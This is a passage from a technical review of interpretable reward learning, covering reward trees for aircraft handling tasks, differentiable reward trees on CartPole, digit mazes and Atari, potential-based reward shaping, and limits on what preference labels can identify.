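| Chase | −0.051 | −0.011 | 0.065 |
| Land | −0.030 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Regret depends on the agent as well as the reward, so the researchers also compared the reward models directly. They produced 200 test flights per task, ranging from nearly optimal to barely better than random, by varying how much planning the agent did. They then measured how closely each model's scores for single steps and its ranking of whole flights followed the true reward. Trees grown with the direct criterion generally did better than those grown with the variance criterion. The networks sometimes did slightly better than the direct-criterion trees, but not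 always. Agents tended to do worse when trained on models whose rankings were further from the true reward, though there were exceptions.

The trees also performed well with flawed labels. The synthetic judge could give the wrong answer about 20% of the time before performance dropped much, and a quarter of the usual number of labels or flights was nearly enough. Performance also dropped little when the judge gave more weight to the end of each flight. These results are encouraging for human labels, but the RoboCar survey suggests that people's labels may differ from a synthetic judge's in ways these experiments didn't simulate.

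Numbers can also make two rewards seem more different than they are in practice. On the following task, flights from the best tree were almost impossible to tell apart from those of the network. (The text gives this tree's regret as 0.158, but the results table gives 0.057, and 0.158 is the figure for the best variance tree.)

### The Chase tree

Bewley and colleagues published a detailed reading of one tree, the one with the lowest regret of the 10 direct-criterion trees for the chase task. The true reward for each step is

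$$r = -\left(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{line-of-sight error} + 5 \times \text{roll} + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\right)$$

The last term is a penalty of 100 that applies only below an altitude of 50. The line-of-sight error is the angle between the direction the aircraft is pointing and the direction to its target.

The tree has 17 leaves and uses all four features in the formula, broadly in the right way. For example, a smaller line-of-sight error leads to leaves with higher rewards. The tree also has the split at the altitude limit of 50 described earlier. Agents using this tree went below the limit in only eight of 500 flights.

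But the tree did not capture the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest distance threshold is 43.3, so its distance rules treat 20 and 43 as equally good. Under the true reward, staying at 43 instead of 20 lowers the total by 23 points per step, or 460 over a 20-step flight. The researchers suggest that the data may not have contained enough comparisons to reveal the difference, and that choosing the pairs more carefully might help. The tree also uses features that do not appear in the true reward, such as the speed at which the distance to the target is changing. The researchers describe this as a sign of some causal confusion.

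An engineer who knew the true formula could reasonably reject this tree. Yet its regret was −0.011, so agents that used it did slightly better than agents that used the true reward. The extra features may even have helped, because penalising an aircraft for falling further behind its target gives it immediate feedback about something that will affect its distance later. But the advantage is only about 1% of the difference between good and random flying, and the researchers chose this tree as the best of 10, so it's safer to conclude that the faults did no measurable harm. The median Chase tree did slightly worse than the true reward, with a regret of 0.040.

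A visible discrepancy between a learned reward and the true one can therefore be harmless, at least for a particular agent in particular conditions. The chase flights lasted only 20 steps. In a longer flight, the agent might get much closer than a distance of 20, where the true reward starts to fall again but the tree's distance rules don't discourage it from getting closer. One can predict this from the tree alone, but the published experiments don't test it.

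Scores can hide faults like these. The tree's rewards correlated strongly (0.903) with the true rewards over the steps of the 200 training flights, but these flights were used to fit the tree, and the correlation doesn't show which distances the tree fails to distinguish. One leaf also contained several steps with a much lower true reward than the rest, and the researchers think a better tree would have split it again, perhaps on altitude. Finding these problems required both inspecting the leaves and knowing the true reward, which the researchers printed directly below the tree.

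### Preferences from real pilots

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) returned to the same tasks in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They described a plan to capture the judgement of fast jet pilots in a reward tree, which could then be used to score trainees' flights and explain the scores. But the preferences in the paper are still synthetic, because collecting enough of them from pilots for several tasks would have been expensive and complicated to organise. The researchers leave that to future work.

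The evidence is also largely the same as in 2022, including the table of regret ratios and the reading of the Chase tree. The paper gives more attention to the practical purpose and adds a few observations about behaviour. For example, the best tree and the best network for the following task both led the aircraft to turn somewhat earlier than the true reward did.

Inspection would be harder with real pilots' preferences than with synthetic ones, which come from a known formula. Bewley and colleagues argue that there is no single correct model of good handling. Experts might agree that chasing an aircraft involves a compromise between a fast response and a smooth flight, but disagree about what "smooth" means or how much it matters. They often recognise good flying without being able to explain why it is good. If a pilot's tree had 43.3 as its lowest distance threshold when the pilot really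 preferred 20, there would be no formula to check it against, and the pilot might not be able to identify the error either. The researchers suggest learning a separate tree for each expert and comparing them, which could at least show where the experts disagree.

Human feedback on these trees remained limited to the small tasks. The abstract of Bewley's doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, awarded in January 2024, mentions real human feedback only for the four benchmark tasks and lists thorough user evaluations in real-world domains as future work.

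### Diagnosis after a failure and prediction before one

None of these papers reports a prediction made from a tree alone and then checked by training an agent. In RoboCar, the researchers saw the agents ignore the goal and then looked for the reason. In LunarLander, they noticed the falling score first. They discuss the Chase tree after describing the flights it produced, and use its altitude split to explain why so few of those flights were too low. In one case they even conclude from the flight paths that a variance-grown Chase tree had not learned the altitude limit precisely, although they could have checked this directly in its splits.

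Diagnosis is still useful, because a low score for the RoboCar agent would not have shown whether to change the labels, the starting position or the length of training, while the tree suggested specific things to try. But someone explaining a known failure can stop at the first odd rule that fits it. The RoboCar tree had at least one split that its designers could not explain, and if the agent had failed in a different way, that split might have seemed like the obvious cause.

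Some of the faults would probably have been easy to predict. Anyone who knew the aim of RoboCar would question a reward for facing away from the goal, and anyone with a map of the maze could see that the high-reward region in FoodLava was larger than the food. The fault in LunarLander is harder to predict because it was a missing rule. A reader would have to think of speed without a prompt from the tree, perhaps by going through the available features and asking which ones ought to matter. The missing distance in the Chase tree is harder still, because nothing about the task makes 20 a more natural choice than 43.

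A reader strict enough to catch all of these would also have rejected the Chase tree, whose agent flew well. We can't tell from the published cases how often that would happen, because the trees studied in detail were selected by their results. The main aircraft experiments produced 60 trees, but only one was read in detail, and it was chosen for its low regret. Bewley and Lecue analyse two trees in depth, one because it failed and the other from a set of runs that had gone well. A more informative test would be to give all 60 aircraft trees to engineers who hadn't seen the results, ask them to predict which ones would produce poor flying, and compare their answers with the measured regret.

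The survey's one successful forecast didn't involve reading a tree. Participants ranked the four tasks by how difficult it was to give feedback on them, and the two tasks where the method later succeeded ranked as easier than the two where it failed. This is weak evidence, because a random ranking of four tasks would produce the same split one time in six. But the question is easy to ask, and the researchers had the answers before they fitted any trees to the survey labels.

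## Differentiable reward trees and the faults read from them

Threshold trees need someone to supply named features, so they are of little use for image inputs. *Interpretable Reward Learning via Differentiable Decision Trees* (Kalra and Brown, 2022) proposed a reward tree that learns its own splits from raw inputs, including pixels. This workshop paper covered two test domains and offered "preliminary evidence" that a tree's structure helps people judge whether a reward matches human preferences. Kalra and Brown posted a longer paper in 2023, last revised in October 2024, that covers a balancing task, mazes made of handwritten digits, and two Atari games.

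Other researchers had already used trees of this kind as policies, training them by gradient descent to choose actions (*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They then converted the trained trees into ordinary decision trees, which earned up to seven times the average reward of a tree fitted in the conventional way. Kalra and Brown applied the idea to rewards because a policy shows what triggers an action but not the reason for it. A reward can also carry over to a robot with a different body, but a policy usually can't.

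### How the tree turns an input into a reward

In a threshold tree, every input goes either left or right at a split. In a differentiable reward tree, it goes partly both ways. Each split takes a weighted sum of the input's numbers and converts it into a probability of going left:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ holds the weights of split $i$, $b$ is an offset, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the split is. Suppose a split computes 12 minus the angle of a pole in degrees, and $\beta$ is 1. The split sends a pole at 10° to the left branch with probability 0.88, a pole at 12° with probability 0.5, and a pole at 14° with probability 0.12. If $\beta$ is 5, the probability at 10° is above 0.999 and the split behaves almost like a threshold. Because the probability changes smoothly with the weights, gradient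 descent can compute which direction to adjust them.

A weighted sum of pixels is too crude for game screens, so the version for these adds a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over the image to pick out local patterns, before taking the sum. In both versions, each split uses the original input rather than the output of the split above it, so a reader can trace each decision to the input.

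A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d - 1$ splits and $2^d$ leaves. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. In this invented example of depth 2, the top split sends the input left with probability 0.9, the lower left split with probability 0.8, and the lower right split with probability 0.3:

| Path to the leaf | Probability | Leaf value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
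| Left, left | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Left, right | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, left | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |

The soft output averages all the leaves, weighted by their probability, which gives 0.79. The hard output uses only the most probable leaf, which gives 1.

The leaf values come from learning too, and Kalra and Brown try two types of leaf. For a multi-class leaf, the designer lists the permitted rewards, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the leaf learns a probability for each. For an interpolation leaf, the designer gives only a minimum and a maximum, and the leaf learns a mixture of the two. With limits of 0 and 3 and weights of 0.29 and 0.71, its value is 2.13. The full formula for the soft reward is

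$$r(x) = \sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x)\,\big(Q^{\ell} \cdot R\big)$$

where $P^{\ell}(x)$ is the probability of reaching leaf $\ell$, $R$ lists the possible rewards, and $Q^{\ell}$ holds the leaf's weights on them. For hard output, a multi-class leaf returns its single most probable reward, while an interpolation leaf returns its usual mixture.

Training fits all the splits and leaves together to the preference labels, using the soft rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The hard output is used only afterwards. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the hard output, which is easier to read, also ranks the labelled pairs correctly.

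Fitting the whole tree at once avoids the equal sharing of credit that caused trouble in the corridor example. But the labels there are still ambiguous, and this method would also favour the corridor. Trajectories A, B and C spent 10, 4 and 0 steps in the corridor and 6, 1 and 0 steps near the goal. If a tree with one sharp split assigns a reward of 1 per step on one side and 0 on the other, the total Bradley–Terry penalty over the three labels is about 0.02 for the corridor split and 0.32 for the goal split. The corridor split has the lower penalty because it separates the trajectories by wider margins.

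### Two aids for reading a split

A split with hundreds of weights can't be understood just by reading it, as "altitude below 50" can, so Kalra and Brown use two kinds of picture, one of which is a heatmap. For a task with few inputs, the heatmap plots the probability of going left for every combination of input values. For small images, it shows which pixels push an image left or right.

When the inputs are game screens, the researchers instead sort recorded ones by how strongly the split sends them left, then compare the two ends of the list. If an enemy explodes in the screens sent most strongly left and escapes in those sent most strongly right, the split presumably detects explosions.

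The CartPole heatmaps below cover combinations that never occurred in the data, as do the boxes of a threshold tree. Sorted screens include only recorded situations. The reader also has to guess which difference between the screens matters, because two Atari screens usually differ in several ways.

### CartPole: a missing boundary

CartPole is a standard test problem in which an agent pushes a cart left and right along a track to keep a pole upright. The true reward is 1 for each step in which the pole is within 12° of vertical and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise.

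Kalra and Brown recorded runs of 200 random pushes. They kept each run going after the pole fell, because stopping early would have leaked information about the true reward. A synthetic judge supplied 2,000 preference labels on pairs of 20-step excerpts.

These labels contain very little information about cart position. With random pushes, the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves its range, so the true reward is already 0 by the time position could affect it. Position changes the reward only when the cart is out of range and the pole is still upright, and the data contains hardly any such steps.

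The researchers fitted a tree with three splits and four multi-class leaves, whose possible rewards were 0 and 1. The heatmaps show that it learned to reward small pole angles, but none shows a clear boundary for cart position. In side-by-side plots of the true and learned rewards, the edges for pole angle appear in both, but the edges for cart position appear only in the plot of the true reward.

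They then trained agents on the tree's hard output, on a neural reward model fitted to the same data, and on the true reward. They tested the agents from the usual starting positions near the centre, and from positions between 2.35 and 2.45 units away, right at the limit. The table gives the true reward that each agent earned, out of a maximum of 200:

| Reward used for training | Usual start | Start at the edge |
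|---|---|---|
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

This is a clear case of silent misalignment. The agent trained on the tree was perfect from the usual positions, so anyone who tested it only there would have approved the reward. At the edge, a good agent has to move inwards at once, but the tree does not reward it for doing so. Kalra and Brown claim on their project page that the tree reveals the problem without any reinforcement learning. That is fair for this tree, since the heatmaps were available before any agent was trained. But the researchers had designed the task to bias the data in this way, and they knew which boundary to look for.

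A reader who didn't know this would still have a reasonable chance of finding the fault. The fault is a missing rule, like the missing speed limit in LunarLander, but here the task description mentions the limits of the track, so the reader can check the tree against them. Common ways of making neural reward models more robust might not help as much. *Preference learning in shades of gray* notes that combining several reward models improves robustness when conditions change but leaves some exploitable blind spots. In CartPole, several models fitted to the same labels could easily share a blind spot.

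### Could the tree have drawn the boundary?

Kalra and Brown attribute the missing boundary to the biased data. A geometric argument, which isn't theirs, suggests that the boundary could also be missing because the tree was too small.

On a plot of cart position against pole angle, the region with a true reward of 1 is a rectangle. The tree's splits must be linear, since the convolutional kind is for images and CartPole's input is a short list of numbers. Each linear split divides the plot along one straight line. An input passes only two splits on its way to a leaf, so at most two lines bound each leaf's region, and two straight lines can't enclose an area. Whichever leaves assign a reward of 1, the rewarded region therefore extends indefinitely in some direction, and the tree will reward states where the pole has fallen, the cart is out of bounds, or both.

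This argument is exact for hard output if the splits are sharp. If many inputs have probabilities close to 0.5, the borders between regions with different most probable leaves can curve, but three splits still can't produce the four straight edges.

The tree therefore had to leave something out, even with perfect data. Pole angle needs two edges, at −12° and 12°, and decides nearly all the labels, so it is unsurprising that the fitting concentrated on it. One more level, giving seven splits and eight leaves, would be enough to draw the whole rectangle. The top split can cut the rectangle along its diagonal, and two further splits on each side can cut out the two triangles.

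The reward is misaligned whichever cause is right, so a reader would be right to reject this tree. But the repair would be a bigger tree if this one is too small to represent the rule, and better labels if the current ones don't contain it.

An experiment could separate the causes by fitting a three-split tree and a seven-split tree to both the original labels and a new set. The new labels would come from runs that start with the pole upright at positions all along the track and beyond its limits. If the seven-split tree misses the cart boundary with the original labels but finds it with the new ones, the original data was the problem. If it finds the boundary with the original labels, the smaller tree's size was the problem. The three-split tree should leave out part of the rectangle with either set.

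The neural network is a rough substitute for part of this experiment. It learned from the same data without such a tight limit on shape, and its agent also did badly at the edge. This suggests the biased data would have caused the failure even with a larger tree. But the network's agent scored only 156.3 from the usual start, so something else was also wrong with the network or the agent's training, which may also have lowered its score at the edge.

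It helps to check whether a tree could have represented a rule before deciding why the rule is missing. A tree with three splits may look simple partly because some rules didn't fit in it.

### Digit mazes: readable with four leaves

To test the method on images, Kalra and Brown built grid mazes in which each square shows a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The reward for a square is the value of its digit, but the tree is trained only on the pixels and preference labels for whole trajectories, without reward labels for individual squares.

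For mazes with the digits 0 to 3, a tree of depth 2 has one leaf for each digit. This is an example the researchers published:

| Digit | Path to the leaf | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top split right, then the 0-or-3 split | 0.05 |
| 1 | Top split left, then the 1-or-2 split | 0.53 |
| 2 | Top split left, then the 1-or-2 split | 2.14 |
| 3 | Top split right, then the 0-or-3 split | 2.96 |

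The heatmaps are fairly easy to understand. The top split uses pixels in the lower centre, which tend to be filled in 1s and 2s and empty in 0s and 3s. The split between 1 and 2 responds to a vertical stroke in the centre, and its heatmap also contains a dark shadow shaped like a 2. The split between 0 and 3 uses the point in the middle of the 3 and the left-hand curve of the 0.

The leaves also show a small error that would be hard to notice in an agent's behaviour. The tree ranks the digits correctly but values a 1 at only about half of what it should. Two squares showing a 1 should be worth as much as one square showing a 2, but the tree gives the two squares a total of 1.06 and the single square 2.14. This error could occasionally make an agent choose the worse of two routes. It seems to matter little in these mazes, since the final version of the paper reports 98.06% of the best possible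 return for a tree of this depth.

An earlier version compared the two leaf types over 100 mazes of each kind. The figures are percentages of the best possible return:

| Digits | Tree depth | Multi-class, soft | Multi-class, hard | Interpolation, soft | Interpolation, hard | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 2 | 71.66 | 71.66 | 98.99 | 97.77 | 99.53 |
| 0 to 9 | 4 | 62.15 | 62.15 | 97.32 | 92.87 | 97.74 |

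The multi-class leaves did much worse, although the designer had supplied the exact list of rewards. In the smaller tree, all three splits learned nearly the same visual feature. With hard output, two leaves gave a reward of 0 and two gave 3, so no input could receive 1 or 2. This fault is among the easiest in the paper to find by inspection, because a reader only needs to know that the maze has four reward values and count the values in the leaves. The researchers tried to fix it with a penalty for using the leaves unevenly, but this made the heatmaps so pixelated that they were harder to interpret.

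The successful tree is readable partly because its task is narrow. Its splits find the pixels that best distinguish a 3 from a 0, given that the image is probably one of the two, rather than defining what a 3 is. The tree would also assign a reward to a 7, but the heatmaps don't make it obvious what that reward would be. When the researchers used convolutional splits on the same digits, the top split separated 1s and 3s from 0s and 2s instead, and they judged the result about equally readable.

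### Digit mazes: harder to read with sixteen

For all ten digits, the researchers used a tree of depth 4, which has 15 splits and 16 leaves. With soft output, it achieved 97.3% of the best possible return, almost the same as the neural network, but this doesn't mean the tree is easy to read.

The researchers sorted the digit images at each split. The top split roughly separates digits with vertical strokes from those with curves. They report that 2, 3, 5 and 8 appear on both sides because people write them differently. Below the top split, the splits on one side respond to the spread of the vertical edges, and those on the other respond to kinds of curvature. The lowest splits specialise in particular digits.

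These descriptions are plausible, but they're too vague to predict the reward for a given image. In the smaller tree, a reader can name what happens at every split and then check the four leaves. In the larger one, the reader has to follow four splits in a row to explain a single reward, and each split has a weight for each of an image's 784 pixels. The same digit may also reach different leaves, and the reader would have to check that those leaves agree. The earlier version of the paper says that this tree "still retains explainability despite increase in depth". A reader may be able to explain its rewards afterwards, one image at a time, but that is less useful for finding an unknown fault.

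The extra depth made the tree harder to understand but barely lowered the agent's return, so someone who looked only at performance would conclude that the method copes well with the harder task.

### Atari: suspicious rewards and unused leaves

The Atari experiments are a much harder test. Each input is a stack of four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Kalra and Brown used excerpts of play from partly trained agents to fit trees with convolutional splits and interpolation leaves between 0 and 1. They compared these trees with T-REX, a neural reward model for Atari that Brown and other colleagues published in 2019.

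In Beam Rider, the player shoots at enemy ships. The earlier version describes a tree with three splits for this game. The top split appears to separate screens where the player hits an enemy from screens where the player misses. The next split assigns a reward of 1 to screens where a hit seems imminent, but a reward of 0 to the yellow flash of a destroyed enemy. The researchers found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently associated both flashes with low reward.

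That explanation could be tested without training an agent, by recolouring one kind of flash in the recorded screens and checking whether the split still sends those screens to the same leaf. Without such a test, the flash explanation is a good guess based on a few screens at either end of a list.

The final version reports that agents trained on the Beam Rider reward never fire, which is consistent with a reward that gives nothing for destroying an enemy. In Breakout, where the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, the tree rewards missing bricks, not hits. A reader who knows how these games are scored therefore has an obvious reason to distrust both rewards.

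Some leaves in the trees also went unused. In one Beam Rider tree, no input reached part of the right-hand side. In Breakout, both lower splits sent every screen left, so only two of the tree's four leaves were used and the hard reward had only two possible values. A reader who assumed that every leaf in the diagram was used would study rules that never applied.

To encourage the tree to use all its leaves, the researchers added a penalty for each split:

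$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big[\log \alpha + \log(1 - \alpha)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average share of inputs that the split sends left, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is weaker further down the tree. The penalty is smallest when $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is meant to send half the inputs each way. But a split can also average 0.5 by sending every input left with probability 0.5, which doesn't separate them. This is roughly what happened in Breakout, where the probabilities at the lower splits all fell between 0.499 and 0.5. The tree now used all four leaves, but the lower splits were even less meaningful than before.

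### Scores against the neural baseline

The earlier version gives game scores for agents trained on each form of the reward for 50 million frames. Each score is an average over 100 games:

| Reward used for training | Beam Rider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output, no penalty | 5,212 | 65.5 |
| Tree, hard output, no penalty | 726 | 45.2 |
| Tree, soft output, with penalty | 793 | 21.3 |
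| Tree, hard output, with penalty | 3,229 | 24.2 |
| T-REX | 4,743 | 55.2 |

The best tree reward beat T-REX by about 10% in Beam Rider and 19% in Breakout, but these margins are not very reliable. For Beam Rider, the researchers fitted trees with three random seeds and several settings, but the agents used a tree from only one of them. Averaging over 100 games reduces the effect of luck in the games, but not the effect of luck in fitting the tree or training the agent.

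An agent that never fires could not plausibly score 5,212 in Beam Rider, since most of the points come from shooting. The agents in the earlier table must therefore be different from the ones described in the final version. This makes it hard to say how much damage the misread flash does. The earlier version describes that fault in the same tree whose soft output beat T-REX. The tree may have done well despite the fault because it still rewarded the moment just before a hit, which would lead an agent to shoot at enemies anyway. If so, the fault was real but mostly harmless under those conditions, like the missing ideal distance in the Chase tree.

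Kalra and Brown describe the tree on their project page as a kind of "alignment debugger". In the paper, they argue that its rewards can compete with those of neural networks, but concede that its good scores in Atari depend on soft output, which is hard to interpret.

### The reward people read and the reward the agent gets

The conflict between soft and hard output is easiest to see with the invented pole split from earlier. Suppose its left leaf pays 1 and its right leaf pays 0:

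| Pole angle | Soft reward | Hard reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8° | 0.98 | 1 |
| 10° | 0.88 | 1 |
| 14° | 0.12 | 0 |
| 16° | 0.02 | 0 |

With hard output, an agent that can't yet keep the pole up gets a reward of 0 at both 14° and 16°, so it doesn't learn that 14° is better. Soft output gives the two angles different rewards, and this gradual guidance usually makes learning easier. Hard output also limits the tree to as many different rewards as it has leaves. Kalra and Brown suspect that this left too few distinct rewards to guide the agent in Atari.

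But the soft split also makes the output prefer 8° to 10°, although the true reward treats them equally. This does no harm in this example, but a reader who follows the hard path to a leaf marked 1 won't see it. The difference between the soft output and the hard path's value grows with more leaves, because every leaf contributes to every reward. In the example with four leaves, the most probable path has only 72% of the probability.

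If the agent trains on soft output while people read the hard path, the tree loses most of its advantage over a saliency map. The hard tree is then a simplified explanation of the reward the agent trains on, and may misrepresent it. Counting the held-out pairs of trajectories that the two outputs rank differently would measure the mismatch. A small number would justify reading the hard tree even if the agent uses the soft one.

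Using hard output everywhere hurts performance far more in some tasks than in others, and least in the small tasks where the tree is also easiest to read. In CartPole, the agent trained on hard output got a perfect score. In the digit mazes, with interpolation leaves, hard output lowered performance by 1.2 percentage points at depth 2 and 4.5 at depth 4. Without the penalty, it lowered the score by about a third in Breakout and six-sevenths in Beam Rider.

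With the penalty, however, hard output did much better than soft output in Beam Rider and slightly better in Breakout. This is possibly because the penalty pushed the splits towards 50–50, which made the soft output nearly the same for every screen, while the hard output could still jump from one leaf to another. Researchers who build policies as trees have since found ways to make splits sharp during training, so that people can read the same tree that training optimised. Doing the same for rewards would remove the mismatch, although the agent would still have only a few distinct rewards to learn from.

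### Later work

No replication or direct extension of these reward trees seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence still comes from the two researchers who proposed the method. Repeating their CartPole experiment with larger trees and different seeds would be easy and would also settle the question of tree size.

The nearest recent work, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), proposes a different structure, in which the reward model first estimates concepts people can understand and then bases the reward on them. The method is also designed to limit the number of human annotations needed to learn the concepts. It addresses the weakness of the deeper trees, where a reader can see what a split does to the pixels but struggles to name it.

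An earlier version of the paper by Kalra and Brown suggests two further uses of reward trees for future work. One is to repair a misaligned tree by asking people which features it lacks and then adjusting its splits and leaves. In CartPole, that would mean asking about cart position, though the tree might be too small to include it. The other is to train a tree to imitate an existing neural reward model and look for faults in the tree. Such a fault could come from the neural model or from the imitation, so the reader would need to test the neural model on the same inputs to find out which.

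## When a difference in structure is a difference in preferences

People who read a reward tree look for parts they didn't expect, such as an extra split or a feature that shouldn't matter. An unexpected part is a fault only if it changes which behaviour earns the most reward. The size of a structural difference doesn't settle this, because two trees that look very different can train the same agent, while changing a single leaf can lead to very different behaviour.

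### Different rewards with the same best policy

Take an invented corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. At each step the agent moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays, and the run ends when it reaches cell 4. A two-leaf tree gives 0 for a step that ends in cell 4 and −1 for any other step, so the best policy is to go straight there. A larger tree for the same task looks like this:

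```
Did the step end in cell 4?
 ├─ yes: +1
 └─ no:  Did the agent move right?
          ├─ yes: 0
          └─ no:  Did the agent stay where it was?
                   ├─ yes: −1
                   └─ no:  −2
```

The larger tree has the same best policy as the smaller one, although it seems to have the CoinRun fault because it rewards moving right for its own sake. It adds 3 to the total of every route from cell 1 to cell 4, so the routes keep the same order. The direct route from cell 1 totals −2 with the smaller tree and 1 with the larger one, while a route that steps back once totals −4 with the smaller tree and −1 with the larger one.

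The two trees differ only by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, defined as adding a difference in potential to each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and ends up in $s'$. The potential $\Phi$ gives each state a number. The discount factor $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In the corridor, $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is minus the number of cells left to go.

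Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and shaping adds only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state $s_0$, and in a long discounted run the term for the final state shrinks toward zero. Without discounting, as Klassen (2016) notes in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, the potential has to be 0 where runs end, as it is in cell 4. Shaping therefore preserves the best policies whatever the rules of the environment. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added term can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping is still the only safe addition even if the best policy has to stay the same under only a much smaller set of changes to the environment.

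Other bonuses can look just as helpful but change which behaviour is best. Klassen describes a 1998 project in which researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards a goal but didn't penalise it for heading away. It rode in circles around its starting point. In the corridor, suppose the small tree also gave a bonus of 3 for each move right. Going from cell 1 to cell 2 and back would then give +2 and −1, so the agent would do best by never finishing. Without discounting, shaping can't create a loop like this, because it subtracts on the way back what it added on the way out. A reader can therefore check for this fault without knowing the true reward by finding a loop that achieves nothing and adding up its rewards.

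### What each change preserves

| Change to the reward | Preferences between trajectories | Best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same ranking, but different Bradley–Terry probabilities | Same |
| Add a constant to every step | Same if the trajectories have equal length | Same if the agent can't affect how long a run lasts |
| Potential shaping | Same if the trajectories have equal length and share a start and an end | Same in any environment |
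| Move reward between the possible results of an action, keeping the average | Can change | Same while the probabilities of those results stay the same |

Adding a constant to every leaf of a reward tree can change the agent's best behavior without changing preferences between clips of equal length. If someone adds 2 to both leaves of the small corridor tree, waiting now earns 1 per step and the agent does best by staying away from cell 4. Bewley and colleagues made their landing rewards negative to avoid this problem.

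Shaping a reward can change the preferences it predicts, even though the best policy stays the same. Suppose one clip shows the agent moving from cell 1 to cell 3, and another shows it waiting in cell 1 for two steps. Both total −2 with the small tree, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. With the large tree they total 0 and −2, and the first clip's chance rises to 88%. Someone who likes to see progress would give labels closer to the large tree's predictions. A learned reward that looks shaped may therefore accurately reflect what people chose.

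### What preference labels can and can't settle

If labels can distinguish a shaped reward from an unshaped one, how much of a reward could they determine in the best case? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming that people choose exactly as a Bradley–Terry formula with a known level of noise predicts.

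If people compare clips of every possible kind and length, their labels determine the reward for every step except impossible ones. This requires some odd comparisons, such as a single step against no step. Labellers usually compare clips of equal length, which leaves the constant added to each step's reward undetermined. In the corridor example, that constant can determine whether the agent ever finishes.

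If people compare only complete runs from the usual starting states, their labels also can't reveal shaping, provided that the potential is the same in all those states. The labels give no information about steps that no run can reach.

Labellers' mistakes are useful because their frequency indicates how far apart two totals are. If people prefer A to B 88% of the time, the formula implies that A's total is higher by 2. If they always prefer A, the labels show only that A's total is higher. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3 to one person and 0, 2 and 3 to another. Both rank the outcomes the same way, but only the first person would give up the middle outcome for an even chance of the best or the worst, which is worth 1.5 on average. Error-free labels can therefore leave out information that an agent needs when its actions have uncertain results. Asking people to compare gambles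 between trajectories would supply that information. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons determine the reward except for its scale, shaping and its values on unreachable steps.

Real labels determine much less than this. In the CartPole experiment, the cart could go out of bounds with its pole upright, but the data contained hardly any examples. People may also judge by regret instead of summed reward, in which case the formula is wrong no matter how many labels there are. The researchers acknowledge both limits, finite data and wrong assumptions about how people choose.

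They also prove that some data, including demonstrations by an optimal agent, can't determine the reward when the environment changes. Such data reveals at most the average reward for each action, not how the reward depends on the action's outcome. If deployment changes the probabilities of those outcomes, a reward that fits the data perfectly can take any value on the affected actions. Labels on short clips are more informative, but they still can't determine the reward for steps that were impossible in training and become possible later. Collecting data in several environments would reduce this ambiguity.

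### One function, several trees

Suppose a reward for a landing task is 1 if the craft is both low and slow, and 0 otherwise. One decision tree can test height first and another speed first, and both will give every input the same score. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) studies this equivalence in classification trees, which sort inputs into categories instead of assigning rewards.

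The order in which a tree tests features can mislead a reader about which feature matters more. A common measure of importance scores each split by how much more uniform it makes the leaves. If half of all craft are low and half are slow, independently, the top split scores 0.125 and the lower split 0.25, so whichever feature the tree tests second seems twice as important. In a larger example with ten relevant features and two irrelevant ones, some relevant features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones, and the scores varied widely between three equivalent trees.

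*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced a method that lists every small tree whose score is close to the best for a dataset. McTavish and colleagues applied it to data on whether people released from prison were arrested again within two years. The method found an average of 12,785 near-best trees, which represented only 2,135 different functions. It found 666 trees representing 55 functions for data on who would accept a shopping coupon.

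They solve this by converting each tree into a minimal logical formula, which is identical for all equivalent trees. Someone reading a reward tree can get much of the benefit by writing out the conditions for each leaf and ignoring the order of the splits. Exact duplicates are probably rarer among reward trees, because each leaf usually has its own value.

The 2,135 functions that remain are a bigger problem for a reader, since they disagree on some inputs but fit the data about equally well. This happens easily when features are correlated. In one of the synthetic examples, a feature X3 matches "X1 and X2 are both true" 95% of the time, and the label matches X3 95% of the time. A split on X3, the feature that determines the label, predicts 95% of the labels correctly, while splits on only X1 and X2 predict 90.5%. If X3 matched the pair 99% of the time, using the pair instead of X3 would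 lower accuracy by less than one percentage point, and chance variation in a small dataset could easily hide that difference.

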